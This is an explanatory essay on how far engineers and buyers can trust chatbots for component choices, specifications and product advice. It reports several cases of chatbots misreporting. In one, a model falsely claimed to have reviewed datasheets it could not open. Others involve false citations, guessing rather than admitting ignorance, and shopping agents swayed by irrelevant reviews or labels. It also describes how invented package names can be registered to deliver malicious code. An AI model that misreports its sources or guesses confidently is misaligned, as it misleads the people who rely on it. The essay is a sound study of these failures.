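The duty to check AI output is stricter in some states than in others. Texas tells engineers to review the output for completeness and accuracy. North Carolina's licensing board goes further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) says engineers must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program and should keep records of the inputs, outputs and calculations. NCEES, a national council of licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that calls for independent checks before anyone acts on AI results. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to engineers in January 2026 with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence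 in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which notes that Idaho hasn't made it law.

The most detailed rules for language models come from PEGNL, which regulates engineers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) asks engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. It accepts that nobody can fully verify the inner workings of most language models, and asks for more human review to compensate. Engineers must also record which version they used and tell clients when AI materially influenced the work. The NSPE's board, by contrast, found no general duty to tell the client, although it recommended considering disclosure.

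Some of this advice becomes outdated quickly. In June 2025 the Institution of Structural Engineers in London (IStructE) published a list of language models' weaknesses, which it had generated with ChatGPT and then checked. Because the list included arithmetic mistakes, the institution advised engineers to have the model outline a calculation and a human work it through. Current models can run programs to do the arithmetic, as GPT-6 Astra could in the physics study. But the list also included invented formulas and clauses, and a program that calculates correctly from an invented formula still gives a wrong answer.

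### Who is liable for the choice

An engineer who follows a chatbot's bad advice can't pass the blame to the software. PEGNL, which regulates engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador, tells its members that they cannot use software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings, and leaves legal liability to the courts. HCR Law's *AI and professional negligence* explains that professionals owe their clients a duty of care, so a professional who passes on a wrong AI answer may face a negligence claim, just as with any other tool. According to the law firm Beale & Co, a binding standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has made surveyors personally accountable for AI outputs since 9 March 2026.

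A client who hires a consultant has somebody to sue and, if the consultant is licensed, a regulator who can take the licence away. Someone who asks a chatbot directly usually has neither. But that doesn't mean an engineer has to make the decision, because the law could hold the company behind the chatbot responsible instead. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given wrong information about fares. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) similarly argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of licensed engineers.

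### What a signature adds

Sceptics reply that an engineer's signature doesn't make a design safer unless the engineer checks it. Suppose that 5 of every 100 designs from a chatbot are faulty. An engineer who catches four of the five reduces the faults to 1 in 100. An engineer who only glances at the designs leaves all five, and the client trusts them more because they carry a seal. In the NSPE's case, for example, the engineer was licensed and experienced, but the client found the errors. Kahneman and Klein, who think that algorithms should stay under human supervision, acknowledge that supervisors become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

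A seal also doesn't guarantee that the engineer named on it checked the plans. In a case that the State of Oklahoma heard in January 2026, a firm had submitted plans with the seal of an engineer who had neither prepared nor approved them. AI wasn't the central issue, but a client would have seen the same kind of seal on those plans as on a careful engineer's.

Defenders of sealing can answer that liability gives the engineer a reason to check that a chatbot lacks, and that licensing boards punish people who seal work carelessly. That is plausible, but ASCE, NCEES and the boards in Texas and North Carolina give no figures on how much sealing reduces failures. Checking also takes time. Looking up whether a voltage regulator's maximum consumption is 60 nA takes a minute, but discovering that the requirements should have included a minimum temperature takes nearly as much expertise as making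 the choice from scratch. So a quick review mostly catches errors that software could also catch, and tends to miss the ones the client hired an expert to find.

Kapoor and colleagues object more broadly to people who treat existing professions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Professional bodies also have an interest in keeping decisions with their members. Those bodies may still be right, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves see institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs reform. But anyone defending a rule that reserves a decision for engineers should have to show that the rule prevents failures.

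Many technical choices fall outside licensing law. Most American states exempt engineers who design products for their own employer, so most circuit boards are sold without an engineer's seal. Someone who buys a smoke detector relies mainly on laboratory tests against a published standard and on the manufacturer's liability if it fails. A detector built at home on a chatbot's advice has neither protection, and a licensed engineer's signature on that advice wouldn't provide either.

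## Whether the specifications a chatbot gives are true

Even a careful engineer will choose the wrong regulator if they work from the wrong dropout voltage, and a formula will give the wrong result for the same reason. A chatbot usually supplies the figures along with the advice, so the value of its advice depends first on how many of those figures are true.

### An early test with real parts

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an applications engineer, someone who helps a manufacturer's customers use its chips, tried it on problems from work and published the transcript. That version couldn't search the web or open documents, so it answered from its training alone. Today's chatbots are far better, but the transcript is still useful because the engineer checked the replies against the datasheets.

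The engineer asked whether the MAX4936 could replace the MAX4937 without changing the board. ChatGPT sensibly advised comparing the datasheets, but also listed three differences of its own.

| | MAX4936, according to ChatGPT | MAX4937, according to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Operating voltage | 2.7 to 5.5 V | 3 to 5.5 V |
| Maximum output current | 25 mA | 50 mA |
| Package | 5-pin SOT23 | 8-pin SOIC |

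None of these three differences exists. The two parts have the same operating voltages and output currents, and both come in a 56-pin TQFN package. A customer in a hurry would have ruled out the replacement because of these errors.

The engineer then asked whether the parts were pin-compatible. ChatGPT said no, and gave the MAX4936 three pins and the MAX4937 six. When the engineer objected that both had far more, it apologised, said it had reviewed the datasheets, which it had no means of doing, and changed the numbers to four and eight. Over three replies it had given the MAX4936 five pins, then three, then four. That inconsistency is a good sign that it was guessing, but a customer who asked only once would not have seen it.

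In answer to another question, ChatGPT said the MAX22025 has a data rate of up to 1 Gbps. The true maximum is 0.5 Mbps, so the answer was 2,000 times too high.

The engineer also tried asking for references. The question was whether the pink or the green wire inside a device called the DS1402D was ground. ChatGPT chose the green wire and, when asked for a source, linked to the manufacturer's datasheet and described a diagram in it that labelled both wires. The link worked, but the datasheet doesn't give the wire colours. When the engineer pointed this out, ChatGPT said the device had red, black and yellow wires, and cited a section of the same datasheet. A reference like this can do more harm than none, because a reader who sees that the link opens a real document may not check whether it supports the answer.

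### A reply that looked right

The engineer concluded that ChatGPT was good at general troubleshooting but failed on narrow questions that needed specific data, though one of its apparent successes is less clear-cut.

A customer had connected seven devices to a controller over I2C, a common way of linking chips with two shared wires, and was getting no response. The connection used 10 kΩ pull-up resistors and ran at the maximum data rate. I2C chips can only pull a wire down to a low voltage, and the pull-up resistor brings it back up. Each device adds capacitance that the resistor has to charge, so the voltage rises more slowly with a larger resistor or more devices. If it rises too slowly, the chips misread the signal.

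The rise time is easy to estimate. With a supply voltage V, a resistance R and a capacitance C, the voltage on the wire after a time t is V × (1 − e^(−t/RC)). The I2C standard measures the rise from 30 to 70 percent of the supply voltage. The wire reaches 30 percent after 0.357RC and 70 percent after 1.204RC, so:

rise time = 0.847 × R × C

The customer didn't give the capacitance. If each of the seven devices adds 10 pF, the total is 70 pF before counting the controller and the wiring, and the rise time is 0.847 × 10,000 Ω × 70 pF, or about 593 ns. The standard allows 1,000 ns at 100 kbit/s, which it calls standard mode, but only 300 ns at 400 kbit/s, which it calls fast mode. So the 10 kΩ resistors would be fine at the lower speed and take almost twice the permitted time at the higher one. Resistors of 4.7 kΩ would bring the rise time down to 279 ns, just inside the limit. (I2C also has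 faster modes, which need smaller resistors still.)

ChatGPT suggested five checks. One was to lower the bus speed, which would probably have worked. Another was to check the pull-up resistors, and it correctly warned that the bus may be slow if they are too large. But it gave their recommended range as 4.7 to 10 kΩ. A customer with 10 kΩ resistors would therefore decide they were fine and go on to the next check, even though they were the likely cause of the problem.

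The engineer noted no error in this reply, which is understandable because the range is common advice and holds at 100 kbit/s. The estimate also depends on the assumed capacitance, and at 35 pF the resistors would just have met the fast-mode limit. Still, the customer had said the bus was running at full speed, and ChatGPT gave a range that holds only at low speed. General advice often contains specific numbers like these, and people are less likely to check them than numbers they asked for.

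### Kinds of specification error

These errors arise in different ways, and some are much harder to catch than others.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented value | A data rate of 1 Gbps for the MAX22025 |
| Value from a related variant | A maximum dropout of 270 mV for the 1.2 V version of the TPS7A02, which is the figure for the 3.3 V version |
| Outdated value | A limit from a standard that a newer edition has replaced |
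| Missing condition | A range of 4.7 to 10 kΩ for pull-up resistors, with no bus speed |
| Nonexistent product or feature | A software package that nobody has written |
| False citation | Wire colours attributed to a datasheet that doesn't give them |

Anyone who opens the MAX22025 datasheet will see that 1 Gbps is wrong. A figure from a related variant is more likely to be missed in a check, because it is printed in the right datasheet. An outdated value also comes from a genuine document. If the chatbot leaves out a condition that applies to a number, the number itself may still be correct. Giving the chatbot the datasheet therefore removes some kinds of error much better than others.

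It isn't always possible to tell which kind an error is. *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a commercial language model how to treat the surface of titanium fasteners for a Boeing 787 fuselage. The model recommended a layer of nickel 15 to 20 µm thick. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work for the manufacturer Chengdu Aircraft, object that a Chinese aviation standard forbids nickel plating on titanium fasteners because hydrogen from the process can make the metal brittle. The standard instead requires a treatment that grows a layer of oxide on the metal. They also object that the model gave no tolerance for the thickness, which would be a missing condition.

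The chatbot may have invented the nickel recommendation or based it on outdated information. The standard took effect in December 2023, so it would be missing from older training text. Liu and colleagues don't name the model or print its full reply, so it's unclear which happened.

Some of the paper's own specifications look wrong too. It attributes a 5 percent tolerance on coating thickness to AS9100D, a general quality management standard that doesn't set coating tolerances. It also calculates a risk of 57,600 per hour and compares this with a limit of 500 per hour that it attributes to the US Federal Aviation Administration, but the agency's guidance allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The case reasonably illustrates how a plausible material recommendation can break a rule, but it isn't reliable evidence of how often this happens or how dangerous it is.

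### Packages and features that don't exist

Programmers build software partly from packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download by name from a public registry. Choosing a package is a technical choice, like choosing a regulator, and a program can check whether the package exists. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 language models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against the registries. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. In total, the models made up 205,474 different names.

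Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern of repetition is probably more lasting. When Spracklen and colleagues ran the same requests ten more times, 43 percent of the invented names came back every time and 39 percent never came back. Asking again would therefore expose many invented names, but a large group would appear as consistently as real ones. Almost 9 percent of the invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages, an error much like giving the dropout voltage of the wrong version of a regulator.

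When chatbots repeatedly invent the same software package, they also create a security problem. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that chatbots kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which didn't exist, and registered an empty package under that name. People downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Lanyado also found that the Chinese company Alibaba had included the package in the installation instructions for a public project. An attacker could have put malicious code in the package. Once somebody has registered an invented name, checking that the package exists no longer protects users.

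Chatbots can also invent features. In 2025 Soundslice, a sheet music software company, found that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations to its music scanner. The screenshots contained guitar tablature typed in ordinary characters. ChatGPT had been telling people that Soundslice could turn this into sound, which it couldn't. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, decided to add the feature because new users kept arriving with the wrong expectation. A chipmaker such as Texas Instruments can't lower the dropout voltage of chips it has already sold to match a figure a chatbot stated.

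### Why models guess

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations partly to the statistics of the training text and partly to the way developers test their models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI at the time.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. Asked three times for the date and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 was released two years after the ChatGPT model that gave changing pin counts, and it behaved the same way.

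A model trained on enough text can usually spell a word that was rare in that text, because spelling follows patterns. But nothing in a person's name indicates their birthday, so the model has to guess the date unless it was in its training data.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is to write a statement. The other is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. Any language model can do the second task in a crude way, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement, and we can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. Suppose we test the model on a mixture that is half true statements and half random errors. They prove that:

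error rate when writing ≥ about 2 × error rate when judging validity

The word "about" covers two corrections. The first is small when each question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The second is small when the model's probabilities match the training text overall, which the first stage of training aims for. The result means that a model that can't recognise the true value of a specification will also produce wrong values when it has to supply one, even if its training text contained no errors.

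Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are in this position. Suppose we read 1,000 randomly chosen statements about components, and 200 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else among the 1,000. The next statement then has about a 20 percent chance of giving a fact we haven't seen, because many facts seen only once imply that many others are still unseen. Kalai and colleagues show that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on facts without a pattern should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear just once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. It will rarely be wrong about the capitals of countries, because they appear many times.

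Many specifications, such as the TPS7A02's guaranteed maximum consumption, are more like people's birthdays than countries' capitals. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because specifications follow some patterns. For example, many small regulators accept up to 5.5 or 6.0 V, so a model that guesses one of these will often be right. But when it is wrong, its answer will look just as reasonable.

The theorem also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further to be helpful and accurate, and they can teach it to say when it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, uses this point to argue that hallucinations aren't inevitable. A simple program that looks up answers in a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The remaining question is why models so often answer when they don't know.

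### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests, because nine of the ten popular ones they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses with a 5 percent chance of being right will, on average, outscore one that admits ignorance. Developers use the scores to choose training methods and model versions, so they end up favouring models that guess. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

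Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because −pt appears on both sides. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

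| Cost of an error, in points | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75 percent as 2. In their own test of aerospace knowledge, Liu and colleagues gave 1 point for each correct option and took away 3 for each incorrect one. This matches the third row of the table, though they probably didn't have the rule in mind.

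A designer can use the same rule to work out how sure a chatbot should be of a value. Suppose that looking up the value takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, worth $15, and that a wrong value means making the board again, at the average cost of $44,000 that Qiao and Dick cite. An error costs about 2,900 times what a correct answer saves, so using the chatbot's figure without checking saves money on average only if the figure is more than 99.96 percent likely to be right. Most wrong values do less damage. If only one in a hundred leads to a new board, the threshold falls to about 97 percent. For a hobbyist who can replace a $1 part in five minutes, a guess may be good enough.

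Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers doesn't guarantee that it will decline often enough. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, although under the stated rule, answering was worthwhile only when the model was at least 75 percent sure.

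Having each model answer a question twice, judge whether its answers agreed, and decline if they didn't reduced errors for all four models. It also reduced the number of correct answers, which would have lowered scores on an ordinary test, but with the penalties stated every model's score improved. This check would have caught ChatGPT's pin counts, but not the invented package names that came back ten times out of ten. Disagreement between answers is also harder to interpret when people ask what to buy, since two different recommendations can both be reasonable.

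### How often current models are wrong

*IndustryBench* (2026) is the test closest to the questions buyers ask. It has 2,049 questions about industrial products and materials, about a fifth of them from Chinese national standards and the rest from product listings. They include which kind of steel pipe suits a long pipeline over difficult ground, and how much heat a particular fuse holder gives off at 500 A. The models had to answer from memory. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, marked each answer from 0 to 3. In a sample of 198 answers, it gave 84 percent the same mark as a human expert did.

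Qwen3-Max also compared each answer with the original standard or listing. If the answer contradicted a safety requirement in that source, its mark became 0, however good the rest was. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 2.08 out of 3, and 54 percent of its answers got full marks. Across all the models, 13.8 percent of answers contradicted a safety requirement, with rates ranging from 2.8 percent for GPT-5.4 to 20.7 percent for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model.

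A model's accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had a higher average mark than GPT-5.4 before the safety check, but contradicted a safety requirement six times as often.

All 17 models did worst on standards and terminology, with an average mark of 1.46, compared with 2.21 on the principles of industrial processes and 1.94 on selecting and substituting products. Training text could explain the gap, since many books and web pages explain how a process works but few repeat the exact wording of a clause in a standard. But *IndustryBench* can't rule out that questions about standards are harder.

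When 13 of the models reasoned at length before answering, 12 of them got lower final marks, and the average loss from safety violations more than doubled. Their answers were about as accurate as before on the main point, but they were longer, and the added details included thresholds and materials that contradicted the source.

These marks may not reflect the error rate of chatbots today. The answers date from February 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger models since. The models tested also couldn't search the web. Nobody has measured how human experts would do, and a fair test would be hard to arrange because experts normally look such things up.

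Looking up a specification may not always settle whether it is true. The questions in IndustryBench began as drafts that Qwen3-Max wrote from standards and product listings. After two rounds of filtering, the remaining drafts were checked by searching the web for evidence of their main facts, and 70 percent failed. Some were presumably wrong, but others may have been correct and based on a listing that no other page confirms. A buyer who checks a chatbot's answer with a quick search would have the same difficulty.

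Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often newer models answer wrongly when they should have declined, using questions from fields such as engineering, law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent.

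A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, because a model that always declines to answer would score 0 percent. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68 percent, and its net score implies that it gets about 22 percent wrong. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong.

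| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of right and wrong answers that are wrong | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is more useful to someone who will check every figure anyway, because it is right more often, but Carbon is much safer for someone who will act on the figure. The last column is only indicative, because nobody told the models about the 3-point penalty for errors, and they might have declined to answer more often if told. Artificial Analysis kept the questions hard by removing those that most models had come to answer correctly, so 24 percent is far above the error rate a user would see on everyday questions. The rate for an obscure row in a datasheet may be closer to 24 percent, but the test doesn't measure that.

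Companies publish their own figures, which are lower and hard for outsiders to compare. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. Within hours it changed this to 2 percent, and the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said the corrected figures were its best estimate of the models' performance. In both versions Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor, so the improvement is probably real. But a designer can't rely on the announcement to know whether errors occur once in 25 answers or once in 50.

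### From one value to a whole comparison

Even if a chatbot gets few specifications wrong, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of values a task needs. Comparing three regulators on seven specifications each takes 21 values, and a whole circuit board takes many more. If each value is right with probability r, and the errors are independent, the probability that all n values are right is rⁿ. For 21 values that are each 98 percent reliable, this is 0.98²¹, or about 65 percent, so about one comparison in three would contain at least one wrong figure.

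| Reliability of each value | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

To be 95 percent sure of the whole set, a designer would need each value to be about 99.7 percent reliable.

However, errors are often not independent. A chatbot that confuses two versions of a chip may get the dropout voltage, accuracy and pin assignments all wrong. If the reliability of each value stays the same, this clustering makes an error-free comparison more likely, because the errors fall in fewer comparisons. If the 20 values are always either all right or all wrong, the chance that they are all right is 98 percent. But clustered errors are harder to notice. The wrong figures all describe a real product, so they agree with one another and none seems out of place to the designer.

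Many wrong values also make no difference to the choice. If a chatbot gave the TPS7A02's own consumption as 0.25 µA, ten times too high, the battery sensor's average drain of about 17 µA would hardly change. But if it gave the output accuracy as 10 mV when the guarantee is 15 mV, a much smaller error, the regulator would wrongly appear to meet the sensor's 12 mV requirement. If only five of the 20 values are this close to a requirement, the chance that all five are right is about 90 percent at the same 98 percent reliability. A designer who can't check everything should start with those five, although finding them means comparing the chatbot's figures with the requirements, and a figure that is wrong by enough may not look close.

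## Whether a chatbot chooses well among real options

Suppose the three regulators exist and the chatbot has their correct specifications, so it only has to choose among them. A good adviser would weigh the differences as the buyer would after some thought, and would give the same answer tomorrow unless something had changed.

### How the weights pick the winner

Imagine a designer who doesn't mind changing the sensor's batteries early, so that a low minimum input voltage is desirable but not essential. The designer also cares about price and about consumption with no load. To add up volts, cents and microamperes, the designer has to put them on a common scale. *MACS* (2026), which describes an experimental shopping system, does this for prices with the formula:

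price score = 1 − (price − lowest price) / (highest price − lowest price)

The cheapest candidate scores 1 and the most expensive scores 0. The same formula works for the other two criteria, where lower is also better. The prices are invented, and the other scores come from the datasheets.

| Regulator | Price | Price score | Input voltage score | Consumption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS7A02 | $0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
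| MCP1700 | $0.36 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| AP2112 | $0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Here are the totals for three sets of weights, with an asterisk next to the winner's total.

| Weights for price, input voltage and consumption | TPS7A02 | MCP1700 | AP2112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.60* | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.50 | 0.55* | 0.50 |
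| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60* |

With the weight of consumption fixed at 20 percent, raising the weight of price from 45 to 47 percent changes the top-ranked regulator from the TPS7A02 to the MCP1700, and hardly anyone knows their own priorities that precisely.

The choice of scale also matters. Adding a fourth regulator that costs $1.00 and is mediocre on the other two criteria stretches the price scale, which raises the TPS7A02's price score from 0 to 0.5 and the MCP1700's from 0.6 to 0.8. With the middle set of weights, the TPS7A02 now beats the MCP1700 by 0.75 to 0.65. A shopping system that scores prices relative to the other search results can therefore change its recommendation because of a product nobody would buy.

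Weights matter much more in choosing a product than in predicting a student's grades. Dawes found that equal weights predict outcomes about as well as carefully chosen ones, but students with good grades tend to have good test scores too, so most weightings of the two rank the students similarly. A regulator that is worse than its rivals on everything, including price, soon disappears from the catalogue. The ones that remain are good at different things, so their ranking depends more on the weights.

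If a chatbot replies that the MCP1700 "offers the best balance", the designer can't tell whether it weighed the criteria badly or just assumed a buyer who cares more about price. Some set of weights would justify any of the three. Once the chatbot states its weights and scores, the designer can object to a weight, redo the sum and see how close the runner-up came. (It could still state weights that it made up after choosing, but the sum would at least show whether they support the choice.)

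Many buyers couldn't tell a chatbot how much each feature matters to them. *Beyond expert users* (2026) points out that first-time buyers rarely know which features will matter to them until they have looked at real options. It finds that leading models still fail to help simulated users work this out when shopping for clothes, films and books, even though simulated users are easier to work with than real ones. Choosing a regulator depends less on taste, but someone buying their first is in much the same position, and may not know that regulators use power even with no load until they read it in the chatbot's answer.

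### Scoring materials against professionals

To test whether models weigh options as experts do, researchers need experts' judgements of the same options. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection* (Grandi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that collected such judgements from 136 professionals with experience of choosing materials. The survey covered four products (a kitchen utensil grip, a spacecraft component, an underwater component and a sports helmet) and four criteria (low weight, strength, heat resistance and corrosion resistance). For each of the 16 combinations of product and criterion, the professionals scored nine materials, such as steel, glass and wood, from 0 to 10.

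*MSEval* (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the same team, describes the survey data. According to the paper, the questions are vague on purpose so that respondents have to supply the unstated requirements themselves. One person may picture a spatula and another barbecue tongs. Only 67 of the 138 people in the published data answered every question.

Grandi and colleagues put the questions to GPT-4, the open model Mixtral, and MechGPT, a model trained further on texts about the mechanics of materials. Overall, the models ranked the materials much as the professionals did, with titanium and composites at the top and glass and wood at the bottom. But they tended to rate materials too highly, and their ratings depended too little on the product. Mixtral, for example, gave titanium a 9 almost regardless of what it was for.

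The models' scores differed from the professionals' by about 3 points on average. At one point the paper describes them as 3 points above the professionals, but this measure doesn't show direction. On a second measure, which does, the models with the simplest prompt scored a little under half a standard deviation too high.

A gap of three points on a ten-point scale is bad in one way, because a respondent who ignored the questions and gave every material the professionals' overall average would also have been roughly 3 points away. The standard deviation of all the professionals' scores was 3.35, and the average distance from the mean can't exceed that.

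But much of that distance may reflect disagreement among the professionals. Suppose three of them score a material 2, 5 and 8, and the model scores it 5. The model matches their average exactly, but its average distance from them is 2 points. The three professionals differ from one another by 4 points on average. Without the average difference between professionals in the real survey, nobody can tell whether GPT-4 was further from a typical professional than another professional would have been.

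Some of the largest gaps also raise doubts about the survey. GPT-4 scored elastomer, a rubbery material, 6.2 points higher than the professionals did for a lightweight kitchen grip, and glass 4.5 points lower for a strong one. On the 0 to 10 scale, the professionals must have given elastomer at most 3.8 on average and glass at least 4.5. Soft rubbery grips are common on kitchen tools and glass ones are rare, so GPT-4's scores look more sensible here than the professional scores used as the benchmark.

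Grandi and colleagues also tried four ways of asking.

| What the model had to do | Average distance from the professionals, all three models |
|---|---|
| Score one material at a time | 3.07 |
| The same, after seeing two worked examples | 3.21 |
| Score all nine materials together | 3.05 |
| Describe how the material would perform, then score it | 3.37 |

The differences were small. GPT-4 and Mixtral overrated materials less when they scored them together, perhaps because a 9 for steel looks less reasonable next to a 9 for titanium. Reasoning before scoring made both models' ratings even higher. Changing the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words had almost no effect.

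GPT-4 and its contemporaries are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current chatbot chooses a material. *IndustryBench* is newer and includes questions on selecting products, but its scores depend as much on the facts in an answer as on the choice. The questions about method are less dated. A test that uses experts as its standard has to give the experts enough detail to picture the same product, and report how far they agree.

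### What sways a choice

Another way to test a choice, without a panel of experts, is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. If a chatbot picks the TPS7A02 when it is listed first and the MCP1700 when that is listed first, either the two parts are equally good or at least one of the answers is wrong.

One test in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) has four models choose between a reference product and one alternative for each of 282 queries, with every pair shown in both orders. A model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50 percent, so position alone can't produce a high score.

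Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, varied the order, prices, ratings and promotional wording shown to shopping agents, which are language models that browse and buy on a person's behalf. The agents' choices shifted predictably and by a lot. A lower price is a good reason to switch products, but a new position on the page or a line of text nudging the reader toward one product is not.

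Labels had similar effects in a study that Columbia Business School summarises. Agents chose products marked "Sponsored" less often and products marked "Overall Pick" more often, with everything else the same. Relying on labels is reasonable for a shopper who knows little about the products, but less reasonable for an adviser who already has the specifications, since the label adds little to them. Choices also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one brand of fitness watch nearly twice as often as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did from the same selection. All three models date from 2025.

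Buyers want different things, so a preference for one watch is hard to call wrong. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the models a rule that makes exactly one product correct. It then adds customer reviews about features the rule doesn't cover. In the main comparison, these irrelevant reviews more than doubled the probability that a model would favour an inferior product, and the effect appeared in all five models.

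The probability of being chosen rose more for products that failed a hard requirement (13.5 percentage points) than for products that met the requirements but cost more (8.1 points). Which product was reviewed mattered much more than what the review said. Moving the review from the best product to an inferior one shifted the choice by about 17 points, while turning criticism into praise shifted it by about 2.

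A designer might paste in a forum thread complaining that the AP2112 is hard to solder, then ask which regulator works down to 1.8 V. If the finding carries over, the complaint makes the chatbot more likely to recommend the AP2112, even though it only works down to 2.5 V. The thread could distract an engineer too, but the complaint would probably not make them like the part more.

Popularity may work in a similar way, since a model has read most about the products that people write about most. For software packages, popularity is a fair criterion up to a point, because a widely used package gets more testing and more bug fixes. It becomes a bias when the chatbot recommends a popular package for a job that a less popular one does better. An answer's sources can also matter. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* found that People, a celebrity magazine, was among the sources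 ChatGPT cited most for product recommendations, and attributes this to a licensing deal between OpenAI and the magazine's publisher. That is plausible, but People also publishes many shopping articles, which a search might return without any deal.

### When looking costs something

An agent can also choose badly because it never looked at the deciding figure. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of this by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models had to choose between packets of coffee. The models had to request each piece of information separately, including the price and the weight. Some had the goal of finding the lowest price per unit of weight, and others had a vaguer goal. In some sessions, each request cost a simulated $10.

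| Goal | Chose the lowest unit price, free requests | Chose the lowest unit price, $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and there was a charge for reading information, the models often skipped the packet's weight, which is needed to work out a unit price. The fall to 29 percent isn't clearly a mistake, because a shopper who really had to pay $10 to read the weight on a packet of coffee would be right not to. The more useful result is in the second row, where the same charge made much less difference when the models had a specific goal.

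Opening pages takes a chatbot time and computing power, and a developer may train a model to save both. Someone who asks for "a good low-power regulator" may then get an answer based on the front pages of datasheets. The user can specify which row of which table to read by asking instead for the regulator with the lowest guaranteed maximum consumption at 85 °C.

### Asking the same question again

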